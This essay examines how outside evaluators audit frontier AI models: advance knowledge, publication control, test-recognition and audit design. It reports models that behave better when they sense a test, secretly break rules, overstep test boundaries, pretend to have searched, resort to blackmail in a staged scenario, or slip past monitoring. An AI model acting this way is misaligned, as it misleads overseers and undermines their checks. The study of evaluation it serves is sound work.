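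Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, had started work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

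These terms cover what METR may see and publish. As reported, they don't specify whether Anthropic learns in advance which tasks METR will use or which records it will read. A team that works on company laptops and asks company staff for help will probably reveal some of this anyway.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, listed in its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope, according to the announcement, much of which thezvi quotes in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI therefore knows the subject of every assessment in advance, but how much more it knows varies.

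Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. The team's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

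METR has a separate agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI knows which run METR will examine, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour.

Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab wants to find out how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI already uses these tests, so it knows every item. This does not undermine a review of the tests' quality, but a model's good score on them would be weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

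The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models during training, which is closer to help with debugging than to an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What an agreed scope leaves open to change

Announcing an audit's scope in advance does little damage if the records are complete and no one can change them anymore. Under those conditions, METR's review of a finished training run would resemble an inspection of KPMG's locked files. But the result would apply only to that run, because it was not chosen at random from all of OpenAI's runs.

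Evaluators can't assume the records they receive are complete. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI, Reuters reports. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There is no evidence that OpenAI left the transcripts out on purpose, but an evaluator who hadn't noticed the gaps would have drawn conclusions from incomplete records. A list of all the records, made before anyone picks a sample, would make such gaps easier to find, much as Colorado's ballot manifests do.

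OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. Interviews with people the audited party picked can uncover a problem, but they can't show how many staff know about it.

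OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Critics still consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

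### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but, as Reuters notes, the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should be conducted. Each company can therefore negotiate how much it learns about its review beforehand.

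Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The demand must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The provider therefore knows the subject of the evaluation in advance and can prepare, but Article 92 neither requires nor forbids the Commission to show it the test items.

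In the United States, Illinois SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers, and California's registry deals with the auditors. To keep an audit sample secret, a state also needs a rule about when the company may learn what is in the sample and what it may change afterwards, because neither a duty to undergo an audit nor a public list of auditors can keep the sample secret by itself.

| Arrangement | What the company learns beforehand | Rule on showing it the test items |
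|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | That METR is at work in its offices | None in the reported terms |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | The claims, models, periods and approved staff | None in the reported terms |
| METR at OpenAI | The training run | None in the reported terms, but METR chooses what to look for |
| Transluce at OpenAI | All the tests under review, because they are OpenAI's own | Not applicable |
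| White House accord | Whatever the company and the evaluator agree | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The purpose of the evaluation and the deadline for access | None |

### The dispute over publication

In October, the companies and the evaluators argued mainly about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed. Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position.

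Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

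That was a change from at least one earlier evaluation. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post.

A developer with the right to redact an audit report can remove much of the evidence behind its conclusions. In November, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible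 interpretations.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Control over publication is a different problem from advance knowledge. A company that cuts a paragraph after the test can't change how many items the model failed, but one that can block whole reports can bias what the public sees. Suppose ten evaluators each check 200 random items, and the true error rate is 8 percent. If the company allows only the five most favourable reports to appear, the average error rate they report will be about 6.6 percent, even though no evaluator's sample leaked. A company that gives evaluators complete editorial freedom can still spoil the measurement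 if it learns the items a month early.

### What a company needs to know before a test

Some tests are dangerous to run without preparation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. The partners had used special configurations, some with lowered safeguards. An evaluator and a company should agree in advance on how to isolate such a test and who can stop it. They can do this without discussing the individual tasks.

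Evaluators also need working equipment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations simply asked a model questions, as a user would. An agent that writes and runs software also needs tools, and if these fail, it may look less capable than it is. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the software around its model and access to two versions of the model and its raw written reasoning. METR could get all of this without revealing its tasks to OpenAI.

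The auditor and the developer should also talk before the audit because it may involve trade secrets and dangerous material. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A biological test may contain information that neither side should circulate widely. The two sides can agree on who may handle such material and where, without giving it to the people who train the model.

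It is hard for a company to help correct a faulty test without seeing the questions, as with FrontierMath. To avoid advance knowledge, the company can review the questions and ask for corrections only after the evaluator has recorded the model's answers. The evaluator should then also recheck a random selection of the answers that counted in the company's favour.

Knowing an audit's topics has a different effect from knowing its tasks. Suppose a model fails 8 percent of tasks in each of ten equally common topics, and its developer learns that an audit will cover two of them. If the developer improves the model on those two topics until it fails only 2 percent, a sample of tasks the developer hasn't seen will correctly show 2 percent for those topics, but the rate across all ten will still be 6.8 percent. If the developer instead trains the model on the audit's tasks, the sample may also show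 2 percent, but that figure won't be accurate even for the two topics.

An evaluator can announce the topic if she limits her conclusions to it or keeps other topics unannounced. Publishing the method is usually safe too, as with Colorado's audits, but publishing an exact scoring rule can be risky if a developer can satisfy it without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Companies may also need warning after a test. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for telling developers about serious flaws before telling the public if this is likely to reduce harm. The warning comes after the first measurement, so it doesn't bias the result. Transluce would need new test items to find out whether the developer's repair worked more generally.

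### When the model recognises the test

The model itself can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. It doesn't need a leaked list of tests, because a scenario may contain clues such as an oddly convenient temptation or a company with an implausible name. An analyst can likewise recognise a manufactured specimen by its packaging.

One way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it records of conversations and ask whether each came from a test or from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 records from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison score was 0.92. These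 scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which may differ from how often it considers the question unprompted.

Another method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, usually with a second model's help, and count how often the reasoning mentions a possible test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. A low rate early in a model's development therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate at release.

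Later figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Anthropic's report on its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, published at the end of that month, put the rate at about 13 percent in conversations run by an automated tester. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo had given no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had seen early versions say so often that they were being tested. Apollo had found no flagrant misbehaviour, but did not think its tests could show much about the model without considerable further work.

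A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning, so researchers also look for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Those patterns may partly reflect other differences, such as style or subject, so this method needs checking too.

### How much awareness changes the failure rate

A model's awareness of being tested affects an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour, which it does in at least some cases. In the 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI varied how aware models were of being tested, and found that greater awareness reduced covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule, and lower awareness increased it. Training against such behaviour had cut its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the researchers could not rule out that awareness of the tests explained part of the fall.

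When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns related to testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the interventions increased misbehaviour. Such interventions can also have side effects, so the size of the increase isn't a reliable estimate of how the model would behave in use.

Nobody knows how large the effect is across models and tasks. In the formula for a leak, k is the share of tests the model recognises, and r is the share of failures it avoids on those tests because it recognises them. How often a model says it is being tested gives only a rough idea of k, and r is usually unknown.

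Suppose a model fails 40 of 1,000 tests, or 4 percent. In 206 of the 1,000 tests, its output mentions that it might be in a test, and it fails none of those.

| Assumption | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness has no effect | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% |
| The 206 would otherwise fail as often as the rest | 40 of 794 | 5.0% |
| The model also silently recognised half of the other 794, and failed none of those | 40 of 397 | 10.1% |
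| All 206 count as failures, whatever the model did | 246 of 1,000 | 24.6% |

The last row applies the auditors' worst-case rule for items they can't test. It is a true upper limit for this sample only if the model mentioned every test it recognised. The second and third rows also assume that the scenarios in which the model mentions testing are otherwise similar to the rest, which may be wrong. A model may mention testing most often in the most extreme scenarios, where it would also have been most likely to misbehave. Comparing the runs in which it mentions a test with the others therefore can't isolate the effect of awareness.

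The effect may not always be favourable. A model that believes a scenario is fictional may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which would make r negative. Apollo Research also cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. Such a model might do well or badly on a test, depending on what it believes the grader wants.

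Better experiments would help. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for deceptive behaviour because they "lack hypotheses and control conditions". The article also describes a well-known test in which Anthropic's researchers repeatedly closed off a model's harmless options until it attempted blackmail. The artificial setting is acceptable for their purpose, which was to show what a model could do. But it can't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use, and a model may find such a scenario easier to recognise as a test.

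### Tests built from real use

A test that starts with a real task gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers described one such test. They took conversations from ordinary use, removed identifying details and the old model's final reply, and had a new model answer from the same point. The method found an unexpected fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

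This is the AI equivalent of a disguised specimen, with similar practical limits. Evaluators must protect users' privacy. They also can't easily replay a long task in which an agent sends emails or changes files, because the new model may act differently and the outside world can't respond as it originally did. If evaluators simulate the responses, the model may detect the simulation. The company also holds the conversations, so it could influence which ones evaluators receive.

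Evaluators can also examine what a model has already done in real use. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes checking whether models attempted subversion while employees were using them. OpenAI will give Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Flagged cases can reveal problems, but they can't give a failure rate because the monitors may miss some failures. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

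Evaluators can solve this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged records, as lawyers do with documents their software has discarded. If an evaluator reads 3,000 unflagged records at random and finds no misbehaviour, she can be 95 percent confident that the rate among them is below about 0.1 percent. In a million such records, there could still be up to about 1,000 cases.

Reading thousands of long transcripts is slow, and the METR and Redwood team delegated much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents. The team warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. People should therefore reread a random sample of the transcripts the agents have read, before seeing the agents' verdicts.

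### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a coding agent changes files that its user has told it to leave alone. The population is all the coding tasks that customers give this agent. The audit has five steps, all of which have precedents, but none of the AI audits described above combined all five.

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Fix and identify the model version | Partly. Evaluators name versions routinely, and researchers have verified a model by its hash in a trial with public models |
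| Draw items the company hasn't seen | Yes, for benchmarks such as FrontierMath, though questions can reach the company once the test begins |
| Run the test | Yes, routinely |
| Compare the result with a sample from real use | Partly. OpenAI has built tests from real conversations, and Apollo's pilot includes internal use |
| Publish what the company knew | Partly. METR and Apollo can disclose redactions and limits on access, but a full record of who knew which items goes further |

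First, the company names the version, and an outsider records a hash of the model's files. Evaluators don't always test a single, final version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. A result for an early version doesn't automatically apply to the product. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, avoids this problem by limiting its claims to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

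The company also gives the auditor a complete list of customers' coding sessions from a past month, without their contents. She compares the number of sessions with billing records to check that none are missing. After the model and the list are fixed, public dice rolls determine which sessions she will use and which 500 tasks she will take from a pool of 5,000 that she has written and kept secret. The company knows the topic and has helped set up the equipment, but it hasn't seen the tasks.

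She then runs each of the 500 tasks once. The model changes protected files in 10 of them, or 2 percent, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.6 percent. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company may have seen the tasks, so she can't treat a second run on a revised model as a fresh sample.

To compare this with real use, she takes 500 sessions from the list, removes personal details and has the fixed model continue each from its original starting point in an isolated copy of the customer's files. She includes only customers who have agreed to this, and limits her conclusions to people like them. This time the model changes protected files in 30 sessions, or 6 percent (interval 4.2 to 8.4 percent). The difference is 4 percentage points (interval about 1.6 to 6.6), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

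The model may have recognised the written tasks as tests, or the customers' tasks may simply be harder. To find out, the auditor rewrites the 500 customer tasks in the style of her test without changing the work involved, much as Parsons and colleagues sent laboratories the same blood with two different labels. Suppose the model fails 8 tasks in both versions, 22 only in the original and 4 only in the rewritten one. If the style made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 2,000 times. Presentation therefore matters, and she should use the 6 percent failure rate on the original tasks as her estimate for real use. She still can't be sure that awareness caused the difference, because the rewriting may have made the instructions clearer. The model's written reasoning could provide further evidence.

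Finally, she publishes a report that gives the version tested, the method, the results and a record of what the company knew. The record lists the date the company learned the topic, the help it gave with the equipment, any tasks its staff saw before the test, and what they could still change at that point. If staff had seen 25 of her 500 written tasks, she would also give a worst-case result of 35 failures, or 7 percent. If the company redacts part of the report, she states how this affects the conclusions. She can publish the record even if the tasks must stay secret for the next audit.
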